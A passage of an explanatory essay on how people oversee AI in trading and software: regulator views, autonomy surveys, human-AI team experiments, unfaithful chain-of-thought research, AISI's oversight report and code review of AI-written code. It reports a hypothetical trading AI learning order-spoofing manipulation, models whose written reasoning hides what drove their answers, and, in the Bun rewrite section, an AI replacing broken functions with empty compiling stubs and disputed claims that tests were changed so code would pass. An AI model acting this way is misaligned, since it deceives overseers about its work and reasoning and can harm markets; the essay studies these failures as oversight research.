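FMSB doubts that supervisors can rely on understanding the models. As models become more complex, staff may be unable to trace an output to the inputs that produced it, and attempts to explain it will "face practical limits". FMSB therefore wants firms to monitor the models' outputs more closely. If a model predicts at ten o'clock that a price will rise by eleven, staff can check the prediction against the price at eleven, even if they can't explain how the model made it. They can also test whether the model gives the same output under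 equivalent conditions. Several participants in discussions with regulated firms in late 2025 took a similar view, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). They thought that understanding a model's inner workings was no longer a tenable basis for approving the most complex models, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

Monitoring outputs works best when a system makes many similar decisions and the results arrive soon. Staff can judge a model that forecasts prices an hour ahead within days, but the five-year forecast about the manufacturer produces a single result, too late to help. Monitoring also lets the first bad decisions through, which does little harm if each is small but can be serious if one of them is the sale of the whole holding. It is therefore most useful in fast markets, where the analyst has the least time to read. It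 is least useful for rare, slow decisions, but those give her the most time to read.

Even in fast markets, staff need to watch more than individual outputs. FMSB imagines an AI that trades bonds and learns from its own results. It might learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders go through, which regulators treat as market manipulation. Each order could be within the firm's size limit, and an analyst who approved them one at a time might see nothing wrong, so the firm would have to look for the pattern across orders.

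FMSB concludes that existing guidance on managing models is a sound basis for governing AI, and it sees no clear need for separate AI rules at present. That conclusion suits its members, who also supplied the evidence. But FMSB also says the risks would rise if an AI traded with full autonomy and no human supervision, or if firms built AI into the controls themselves.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, thinks the present arrangement may not last. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on human approval for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic". She added that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that more sophisticated governance may be needed. She agrees with FMSB that trading firms now use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but her source is FMSB's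 own review, so her agreement is not independent confirmation.

Breeden differs from FMSB in what she expects next, warning that firms' use of agents in trading "could change quickly". She also warned that agents responding alike to the same event could worsen a fall in prices. Each agent could stay within its own firm's limits while this happened, so she raised the possibility of market-wide controls, such as a shared kill switch.

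According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, Hong Kong's securities regulator also does not require a person to approve every output or action. It wants controls to match an application's authority and possible effects.

### How much autonomy financial firms allow

The newest official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full questionnaire. Legal 500 reports that 80 per cent of those 105 had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

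Few firms expected to let agents take the most consequential actions soon. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10 per cent of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself either, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

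The Bank's 2024 survey also found a figure of 2 per cent, but that was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms. If 100 firms each have 50 uses of AI, and two of the firms each run one autonomous agent, then 2 per cent of firms have such an agent but only 0.04 per cent of uses are autonomous. Comparing the two figures therefore cannot show that autonomy has stood still.

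Neither figure measures how much AI runs without human approval. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *About AI In Financial Services* (2026), a further 24 per cent of uses in 2024 were semi-autonomous, meaning that their designers intended people to oversee critical or ambiguous decisions. If the AI made the other decisions alone, about a quarter of all uses already involved some decisions that nobody approved. Similarly, an agent that can only refund small sums does not have broad autonomy, but it might still pay those refunds without asking anyone.

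Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap between these figures and those from other surveys. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That means about 58 per cent of all the firms gave agents autonomy, which is plausible only if "autonomy" includes quite minor powers. Definitions less easily explain another EY finding, that across all sectors 41 per cent of organisations said they let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21 per cent let them start financial transactions. The British figures may therefore reflect the caution of a heavily regulated industry more than the habits of business in general.

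### Evidence that would refute each view

If oversight pays for itself, firms should be slow to give AI control of consequential decisions even where no law stops them, and those that rush should lose money or customers. Narayanan and Kapoor say the figure to watch is the speed of adoption. Their view would be wrong about any lightly regulated industry where firms quickly handed over such decisions and still led their competitors several years later, after the rare, expensive mistakes had time to occur.

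The low autonomy of AI in British finance is only weak evidence that human oversight can survive competition, because regulation could explain it just as well. Participants in the Bank of England's discussions said that cautious risk departments may be delaying the use of AI, partly because of a shortage of expertise and partly to show supervisors that the firm complies.

Many bankers also expect to delegate more. FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, and 76 per cent expected banks to make autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63 per cent would use a model whose decisions they could not explain if it outperformed an explainable one. SAS and Microsoft sell AI software to banks, and respondents may not act on their stated intentions. Still, the second answer is what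 one would expect from Hendrycks's account of selection, since it favours performance over understanding.

That answer is compatible with oversight through limits, which does not require anyone to understand the model. If this form of oversight is replacing approval, we would expect firms to approve fewer individual decisions, spend more on testing and monitoring, and keep their losses within the bounds they set. Repeated large losses from actions that broke no limit would refute the claim that limits are replacing approval.

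Firms may also compete over the limits they set on what their AI can do without approval. A firm that lets its AI sell a million shares without asking will act faster than one that stops it at 100,000, and the slower firm may raise its limit in response. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that firms have a reason to stop raising their limits if they bear their own losses. If they do not, competition will weaken the limits instead of the requirement for human approval.

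Many banks still lack the controls that such oversight would need. In the survey that IT-Online reports, 42 per cent had no defined kill switch for a model that crosses its limits, and only 19 per cent monitored their models for drift in real time. Lewis Silkin finds the same weakness in the British survey, where many firms reported human approval and review before deployment but far fewer reported continuing to monitor afterwards. A firm that stops approving each decision has to do most of its checking while the system runs, and these firms are weakest at that kind of checking.

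## Whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Both sides of this argument need to know how often the trading firm's analyst would catch a mistake. Her review only adds delay unless she and the AI together make better decisions than the AI would alone.

This is a demanding test, because a reviewer can also reject good advice. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. The analyst wrongly rejects a share r of its good recommendations and catches a share c of its bad ones. Together they are right in a share

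a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

of cases. That is better than the AI alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than ar. If the AI is right 90 times in 100 and she catches half of its ten mistakes, she rescues five decisions. But if she also rejects one good recommendation in ten, she spoils nine. The formula treats all mistakes as equally expensive. If a bad sale cost the firm ten times as much as a missed good one, rescuing five decisions would easily repay spoiling nine.

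### How teams compare with the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

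The average covers very different cases. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of experiments with the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. A likely reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

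The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 when they chose between fixed options, as the analyst does when she approves or rejects a sale. They gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, give a newer estimate based on 420 papers and covering only generative AI. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments excluded. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

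In the newer data, people's scores improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but this does not necessarily mean that explanations helped them catch errors. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with the AI will raise their scores, even if they catch none of its mistakes.

Teams can also fail because people trust the AI too little. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, describes a study of hundreds of radiologists. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, but using it did not improve their average performance. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as new evidence, even though the AI had often looked at the same information they had.

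### The record of advanced chess

Chess offers a longer record of people working with machines that had overtaken them. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in an "advanced chess" match, in which each player used a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov attributed the closer result to the computers, which had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

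In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Garry Kasparov reports that teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who beat grandmasters who also had computers, and Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the machines. People could therefore still improve on a computer's play eight years after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. A reviewer who is weaker than the AI can still improve its decisions if she knows where it goes wrong.

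The end of that advantage is harder to date. Gwern thinks human mistakes increasingly decided games from about 2007. In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen still presented human-machine teams as stronger than machines alone. The human contribution appears to have shrunk as the engines improved, but there is no agreed year in which it reached zero.

Markets differ from chess in ways that could keep the analyst useful for longer. A chess engine has complete information about the board, fixed rules, and the ability to play millions of practice games. In markets, the analyst may know something that the AI was never told, such as the promise to a client not to sell before the end of the quarter. But she is less able to check the AI's suggestions than a chess player, who can test a move by working through the possible replies. She has no similar way to predict what other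 investors will do this afternoon.

### Routes through a maze and forecasts of a price

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations helped 1,626 people work with an AI. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so each could correct the other. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive. They scored 82 per cent alone, and the AI scored 84 per cent. When people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, they scored 89 per cent. When the AI also explained its answer by highlighting the words that had influenced it most, they scored 88 per cent. Across the study, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

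To explain this, two members of that team, Fok and Weld, later argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI but do not establish whether the review is positive, so the reader still has to read all of it.

A better explanation would let people check an AI's answer without having to work it out themselves. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Finding a route through a large maze is slow, but the reader can quickly follow the drawn one and reject it if it crosses a wall, without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the route. Even so, a bad route does not prove that the maze has no way out. Nor is a route to one exit enough to show which of three exits is nearest, because the reader would need the shortest route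 to each.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were known.

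*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people catch AI errors by asking them to find the true exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. A highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but it made them accept fewer in large mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because readers had to match each word to the maze. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced mistakes, which suggests that people decide whether checking is worth the effort.

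In a follow-up group of 15, the highlighted route changed colour wherever it broke through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But the experimenters had designed the AI so that every wrong answer came with an illegal route, and a real AI can be wrong even when its explanation has no visible flaw.

The analyst's task is only partly like the maze. Suppose the AI predicts that the manufacturer's shares will fall by 4 per cent because the company has lost its largest customer. She can check the customer's announcement, its date and the name of the company, but not whether the price will fall. Other investors may have known about the loss for weeks, or good news may arrive later that day. Fok and Weld note that verification is of limited use when chance partly determines the outcome. They list a study of stock price prediction in which written reasons did not help people outperform both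 the AI and their own unaided predictions.

Even the closing price would be a poor test of the analyst's judgement. If the AI's forecasts are right 55 per cent of the time, 45 in every 100 will be wrong even when they were made properly. Fok and Weld therefore suggest judging a reviewer by whether she relied on the party more likely to be right, herself or the AI, given what anyone could know at the time. By that standard, an analyst who approves a well-founded forecast has done her job even if it turns out to be wrong.

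An analyst can catch many of an AI's errors by checking the facts behind its forecast. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. The models misunderstood financial concepts, carried errors from one step to the next, and relied on outdated or invented information. An analyst could find many of these faults in ten minutes if the AI linked each claim to a company filing. Such links can make people less likely to accept wrong answers, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but few people inspect the evidence behind them.

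### Experiments with newer models

Better explanations from newer models may help in some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test and ChatGPT-5's answers to them. The researchers chose the questions so that exactly six of the AI's answers were right. Each of four groups of 20 participants saw something different beside the AI's answer.

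| Shown beside the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60 per cent. They also rated those explanations clearer than the expert's. The result fits the verifiability argument, since a reader can follow a logical argument step by step. However, the groups were small, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

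The advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI was right 60 per cent of the time, the best group corrected 19 of every 40 wrong answers and spoiled between six and seven of every 60 right ones. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 times in 100, they would correct between two and three of its five mistakes and spoil about ten of its 95 right answers. At these rates, review improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 81 per cent of the time. People would probably reject less advice from an AI they knew to be more accurate, but they might then catch fewer of its mistakes.

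Explanations helped much less with visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37 per cent of the time alone, 50 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 49 per cent after seeing an explanation as well. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

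Other recent experiments are similarly discouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones, and did not improve average accuracy. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found no significant change in accuracy when a model supplied written analysis for predictions of people's incomes or of whether offenders would commit another crime. As with a future share price, no explanation available at the time of the prediction can confirm what an offender will do.

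Investors may not respond much to reasons. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 400 South Korean employees AI recommendations for a hypothetical pension. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the advice. The experiment did not include mistaken advice for them to catch, so it did not test whether a rationale helps people notice errors.

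Evidence from a working trading system is scarce. *AllPath* (2026) reports on an AI trading agent that proposes changes to its own approach. Of 57 proposals that people had to review in a chat, they approved 53 and rejected one, and newer proposals replaced the other three. The low number of rejections could mean that the proposals were good or that the reviewers were barely checking. In an earlier period, people had rejected two of six proposals that the agent made after reflecting on its results. Every rejection came from a person, so the system's automatic checks had not made the reviewers redundant.

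### Automation bias and the clock

An explanation also takes time to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who received a written explanation spent four times as long on their second decision as those who received none. Whatever the type of explanation, people spent only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. That is risky when an analyst and the AI have both relied on the same mistaken news item, because the AI's agreement will make her check less.

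Automation bias can affect experts as well as novices, though less strongly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, giving them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

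Time pressure has a less consistent effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they did half the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

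People with longer to decide were more likely to drop their own answer for the AI's, according to earlier work cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake thought for longer but tended to accept more wrong advice. In the maze experiments, by contrast, people accepted less wrong advice when the bonus was larger. This may be because people solving a maze can use extra effort to check the AI's answer, whereas people who cannot verify an answer can only think about it for longer.

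These experiments give reason to doubt that a longer explanation would help a trader who has ten minutes to decide, and better reason to expect that a short one pointing to facts she can check would help. None of them tested a trader in that position using a current language model.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In the examples so far, an explanation did not have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A reader can use a valid route through a maze even if the AI found it by luck. So Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters less than whether it lets people verify the answer. But the analyst cannot verify a price forecast, so she judges it partly by the quality of the reasoning in the explanation. This helps her only if that reasoning produced the forecast.

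In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

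Both models are now old, and a hint is unusually easy to use without working through any steps. A model's chain of thought may include more of what affected its answer when a problem requires long reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that a chain of thought can read like a complete argument while leaving out what changed the answer. At the trading firm, the AI might recommend selling because its inputs included a well-known investor's opinion, yet give the lost customer as its reason. The analyst could confirm every stated fact without learning that the investor's opinion had led to the recommendation.

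Chains of thought are still among the best evidence available to people who oversee AI. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how long that will last. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities, and reviewed the research. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

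AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, finds that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, partly because current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. Developers may move to designs that reason entirely inside the model's internal state, and the experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. If they do, one of the strongest sources of oversight will disappear. The report recommends that developers track such changes, preserve the features that oversight depends on, and invest in other methods as a fallback.

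Anthropic's low percentages are compatible with AISI's view that current methods largely work. A developer who reads thousands of chains of thought can find a recurring fault even if most of them don't mention it. But the analyst has only one recommendation and one set of reasons, so a single omission can mislead her.

She can partly protect herself by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. If the AI names the lost customer as its reason, she can remove that news item from its inputs and run it again. If it still recommends selling the whole holding, the lost customer was not essential, and she should ask what else the AI is relying on before she approves the sale.

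## Whether people can inspect code as fast as AI writes it

An AI's stated reasons may leave out what led to its recommendation. Code does not have this weakness, because it is what the computer runs. Suppose the trading firm's AI writes its strategy as a program that sells a company's shares when their price has fallen three days in a row and the company has lost a major customer. An engineer can read those conditions and work out what the program will do with any set of prices and news. She can also confirm that no order will exceed 100,000 shares. She can't tell from the code whether the strategy will make money, since that depends on other investors.

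She cannot read the AI that wrote the program in the same way, because it is a neural network. A network stores what it has learned as weights, which are numbers it multiplies its inputs by. If it had only two weights, and forecast tomorrow's price change as 0.3 times today's minus 0.1 times yesterday's, she could read it like any other rule. Large language models have billions of weights, and no single one stands for a condition such as the loss of a customer. She can compare files to check that the firm is running the version it tested, but she usually has to run the network to find out what it does with a particular news item. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but they cannot yet turn a large one into a text that someone could read from beginning to end.

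A firm that wants to inspect how it makes decisions therefore has a reason to let the AI write a program, and to run that program instead of the network. But someone then has to read the code that the AI quickly produces.

### Review as a queue

Changes to a program wait for a reviewer much as customers wait at a counter. Suppose they arrive at an average rate of a per day, and the reviewer can deal with r per day. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, the simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review as

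1/(r − a) days,

as long as a is less than r.

If a reviewer can handle 10 code changes a day and 8 arrive, she returns each one after half a day on average. If 9.5 arrive, the average rises to two days, although she has only 19 per cent more work. She still has 5 per cent of her time free, but that leaves her little room to catch up when several changes arrive together. The average number of changes in her queue, including the one she is reading, rises from 4 to 19. Above 10 a day, the backlog grows without end. At 12 a day, she falls behind by two changes daily, or 500 over a working year of 250 days.

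The firm could hire more reviewers. If arrivals doubled from 8 to 16 changes a day, it would need to raise its capacity from 10 to 18 to keep the average time at half a day. The reviewer could also read less carefully. When 9.5 changes arrive each day, she can cut the average time from two days to 0.4 by handling 12 a day instead of 10. In an eight-hour day, that means giving each change 40 minutes instead of 48. Because skimming a little removes most of the delay, an overloaded reviewer has a strong temptation to do it.

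### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how code review changed at a company that sells customer-support software. The company has several hundred engineers and pays for AI coding tools without limiting their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

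The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. AI may not account for the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

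The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each person therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company came to rely on AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
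| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had tripled, so people commented on more of them than before, even though they commented on a smaller share. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Human review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. The time to finish that share peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times for all pull requests recovered sooner because more of them bypassed this kind of review. In the queue model, this corresponds to the company sending some work elsewhere so that less reached the human reviewer, while she worked no faster than before.

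Less human attention did not lead to an obvious surge in faults. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91 per cent. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. After merging AI-authored code, developers opened more bug fixes, but new features increased by almost the same amount.

He and colleagues warn that these measures do not capture defects, failures in service or how hard the code will be to maintain. The changes given the AI label may also have been the safer ones. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests in general, but without the company's record of reported faults, the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. The same figures could appear if human comments had seldom prevented serious faults, if AI reviewers were catching what people used to catch, or if faults were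 building up unnoticed.

Developers also chose for themselves when to adopt AI, so the size of its effect on output is uncertain. Because the company had generous budgets and many new projects, He and colleagues regard it as an unusually favourable case. The case most clearly shows how pressure from inside a firm can reduce human review. The target counted merged changes, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them.

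### Code written and software released

Merging more code gives a firm an advantage over its rivals only if customers benefit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code led developers to record 40 per cent more changes. The total gain reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone.

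Software releases rose far less than the amount of code. According to MIT Sloan, the developers who used AI had 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases than those who did not. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports a 20 per cent rise in releases, against a 741 per cent rise in lines of code.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, the two would be like left and right shoes, and more of one would be useless without more of the other. A standard formula shows how close 0.25 comes to that. If AI effort, A, and human effort, H, have equal weight, output is

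((A⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3).

When AI effort (A) and H are both 1, output is 1. Tripling A raises output to 1.24, and no increase in A can raise it above 1.26 while H stays the same. These figures assume equal weights for illustration. Gwern's use of Amdahl's law leads to a similar ceiling.

Review is only part of the human work between writing code and releasing it. People also decide what to build, fit the pieces together and deal with customers. A firm that removed the human reviewer, as Gwern would conclude it should, would still have to wait for this other work. More releases might not win it more business, either. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. In markets like these, a careful firm may lose less to a faster rival than one would expect from the figures for code.

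### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 one engineer supervised AI as it rewrote an entire program, far more code than he could have read closely in the time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the AI he used, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

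Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the AI, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, with some translating and others looking for mistakes in the results. The new code did not compile at first, and fixing one set of problems revealed about 16,000 errors. When Sumner told the AI to make everything compile, it began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He had to change his instructions to stop this.

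Bun already had a large collection of automatic tests written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one operating system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new version after eleven days, once it had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He had read "a lot of the code", comparing old and new side by side. At 400 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful review, one person would need about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to read the million lines he merged.

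By July the rewrite had produced 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Sumner reports that his team fixed them all, and that the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. In one regression, the AI had translated a check almost word for word. The code inside the check always ran in Zig, but the Rust compiler removed the whole check, including a step that the program needed, from the version meant for users, while the version that developers used for testing still worked.

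Another regression came from a temporary number that nobody had replaced. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. The tests missed the problem, but a comment beside the number described it as a stand-in, so a person reading that file might well have caught it.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported that others disputed how strict the tests were, claiming that some had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but this does not rule out changes to them. If the same AI is allowed to edit both a program and its tests, somebody needs to read the test edits especially carefully.

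Releasing the new version took much longer than writing it. Sumner merged it on 14 May but did not yet feel confident enough to release it. Anthropic put it into its own coding tool in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The stable version for everyone else came out on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced fixes for over 2,900 issues. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced 166 more. These totals are poor evidence about the rewrite because they can include faults that predate it.

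Shortly before the August release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeatedly missed release dates and counted over 5,000 open pull requests. React, a widely used tool for building websites, had 441. He quoted Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude". One would expect such a backlog when changes arrive faster than people can deal with them, although some of the pull requests may be drafts or duplicates that nobody intends to merge.

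Even opponents of AI-written code may be unable to go back to reading all their code themselves. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes a developer who objects to AI and has started his own version of the JavaScript platform Bun from its old Zig code. He plans to clean up the code with AI tools first because he thinks sorting through some 600,000 lines by hand is unrealistic.

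### What tests and proofs can replace

Tests could replace so much reading at Bun because they already defined what the program should do. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that anyone trying to do the same would need an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The trading firm might manage this if its AI rewrote an existing program for placing orders, since engineers could give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. A new strategy has no older version to compare against, and a backtest cannot fill that gap because past prices do not include a correct answer for every decision.

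A test also covers only the cases that someone thought to include. Suppose the order program accepts 10,000 possible prices and any quantity up to two million shares. That makes 20 billion combinations, and a million tests would cover only one in 20,000 of them.

A mathematical proof can cover every case. Suppose an AI asks a program to sell some of a firm's shares. If the program always sells either the number requested or the number the firm holds, whichever is smaller, it can never sell more than the firm holds, however many the AI requests. For a real program, the proof might need thousands of steps. An engineer or an AI writes them in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Finding a proof can take many failed attempts, but the checker only has to go through the finished one, and nobody needs to trust whoever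 found it.

This also avoids part of the difficulty with weights. Even if the quantity q comes from a neural network that nobody can read, the proof still holds, because it depends only on the short program that limits the order. If the AI rewrites that program ten times a day, the checker can check every version without adding to the engineer's queue, as long as the property it has to prove stays the same.

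The engineer must still decide whether the property is the right one. "Never sell more than the firm holds" would allow the program to sell every share for a penny. The property also relies on h being correct. If confirmation of a sale arrives late, h is out of date, and the program could sell the same shares twice without violating the proven property. To prevent this, the engineer would have to notice that h should exclude shares in orders already sent.

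Noticing this takes knowledge of trading, but she can give her attention to one line instead of thousands.

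## Whether simulation shows what a decision will do

An engineer who missed the problem with late confirmations could still find it by running the program. She could connect it to a simulated exchange that confirms every sale a minute late and see whether the program sells the same shares twice.

Simulation appeals to a firm racing a rival because the checking happens in advance. The firm can run its tests on Sunday, and the AI can sell at ten on Monday without waiting for the analyst. If the tests caught as many mistakes as the analyst does, the firm would keep the benefit of review without giving its rival a ten-minute lead.

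Suppose an AI recommends selling a company's shares under a rule that says to sell when the price has fallen for three days and the company has lost a major customer. If a backtest shows that the shares kept falling in 60 of 100 past cases, the rule looks useful, but the analyst still doesn't know whether they will keep falling this time.

A stress test replaces historical data with conditions the firm fears. The engineer might remove half the buyers, or cut the price by 15 per cent in ten minutes, and find that the program keeps selling at any price. She learns how badly the sale could go, but not how likely that is.

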